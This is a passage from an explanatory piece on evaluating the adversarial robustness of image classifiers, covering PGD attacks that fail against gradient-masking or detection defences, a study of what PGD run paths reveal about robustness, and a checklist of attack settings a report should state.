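They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated strongly instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the difference between class scores around an image, it stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level after a very small change to the image, then levelled off again. The gradient describes the slope on one of these plateaus but gives no information about the next jump, so taking more steps revealed the problem but didn't solve it.

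Their successful attack averaged over many plateaus. At each of 100 steps, it estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation limit. This reduced accuracy to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and to 0% on the other. The attack used about two million perturbed images for every image it attacked, compared with 40 gradient computations for a 40-step PGD run. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the defence made adversarial training worse.

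An attack with the wrong objective can fail without showing any of the signs in the table. Another of the 13 defences adds noise to the input and rejects an image if the class scores change too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD on the usual loss makes the model abnormally confident in a wrong class, which makes the image easier to detect, so running the attack for longer could make detection easier still.

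Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD but changed its objective to making the class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. Every attack fooled the classifier. The simpler version of the detector caught only 17% of the attacks, and a version with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When the objective also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

### What the path of a run can and can't show

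The fluctuating loss in the k-winners-take-all test was a useful sign that the attack was not working well. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, tested whether the path of a PGD run also shows how robust a model is. It trained a small network three times on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, once normally and twice with adversarial training, at limits of 0.1 and 0.2 (on a scale of 0 to 1). It then measured accuracy under an attack with 20 steps of size 0.25ε and three random starts, counting the worst result for each image.

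| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The study recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per network and compared three measures: the loss at each step, how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, and the first step at which the model misclassified the image.

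The study concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses (0.388 and 0.440) but different accuracies at ε = 0.2 (8.4% and 68.2%). But the published loss curves are for ε = 0.1, where the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar losses would be expected. To support its conclusion, the study would need to compare losses and accuracies at ε = 0.2.

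The gradient result is more convincing. Early in the run, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the network trained at 0.2, whose gradients were less consistent, was more accurate under attack at both limits. So, at least for these networks, consistent gradients alone are not a sign of robustness.

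According to the study, the step of first failure separated the networks most clearly. However, this measure already contains most of the information in robust accuracy, because it shows how many images survive the whole run. It also can't separate the two adversarially trained networks by much at ε = 0.1. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy suggests that about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived even the three-start attack, so the timing of failure applies to only a small share of them.

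These findings come from one small network design and one dataset, so they may not carry over to larger models. They still support using the path to check the attack, for example to see whether the loss has levelled off, and judging the model by its accuracy under the strongest attacks available. The study did not run AutoAttack, so its robust accuracies could also be too high.

### What a report needs to state

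The IBM HEART-library guide reports that PGD reduced a small image classifier's accuracy from 81.39% to 46.4% on 1,000 images. The results table includes memory use and running time, but not the perturbation limit, the step size or the number of steps. Without those settings, a reader can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the attack was strong.

The same table has two entries for that model with 10,000 images each, one run on a CPU and one on a GPU. Clean accuracy is 83.46% in the first and 81.28% in the second. Rounding differences between machines are very unlikely to explain a gap of about 218 images, so the runs may have used different images or a different version of the model. A report can rule out such doubts by stating:

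- The model and its exact weights, any preprocessing, and whether its predictions are random.
- The test images, how many there are, and the model's clean accuracy on them.
- The library, its version and the function, with all settings written out, including those left at their defaults.
- The norm, the perturbation limit and the pixel scale.
- The start, and for a random start, the distribution it comes from.
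- The step size in absolute units, the number of steps, and any rule that changes the step size during the run.
- How the attack enforces the limit and the pixel range, and whether it rounds the final image to whole pixel values.
- The loss or other objective, whether the attack is targeted, and whether it uses true or predicted labels.
- The number of runs per image, the random seeds, and whether the figure is an average or the worst case for each image.
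- Whether the attack returns the last image or the best one from the run.

These settings let someone else repeat the attack. To judge its strength, a reader also needs the model's accuracy under FGSM, with different numbers of steps and restarts, and at increasing perturbation limits until accuracy is close to zero. A transfer attack and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack provide a further check, as does an attack designed for the model's defence, if it has one.
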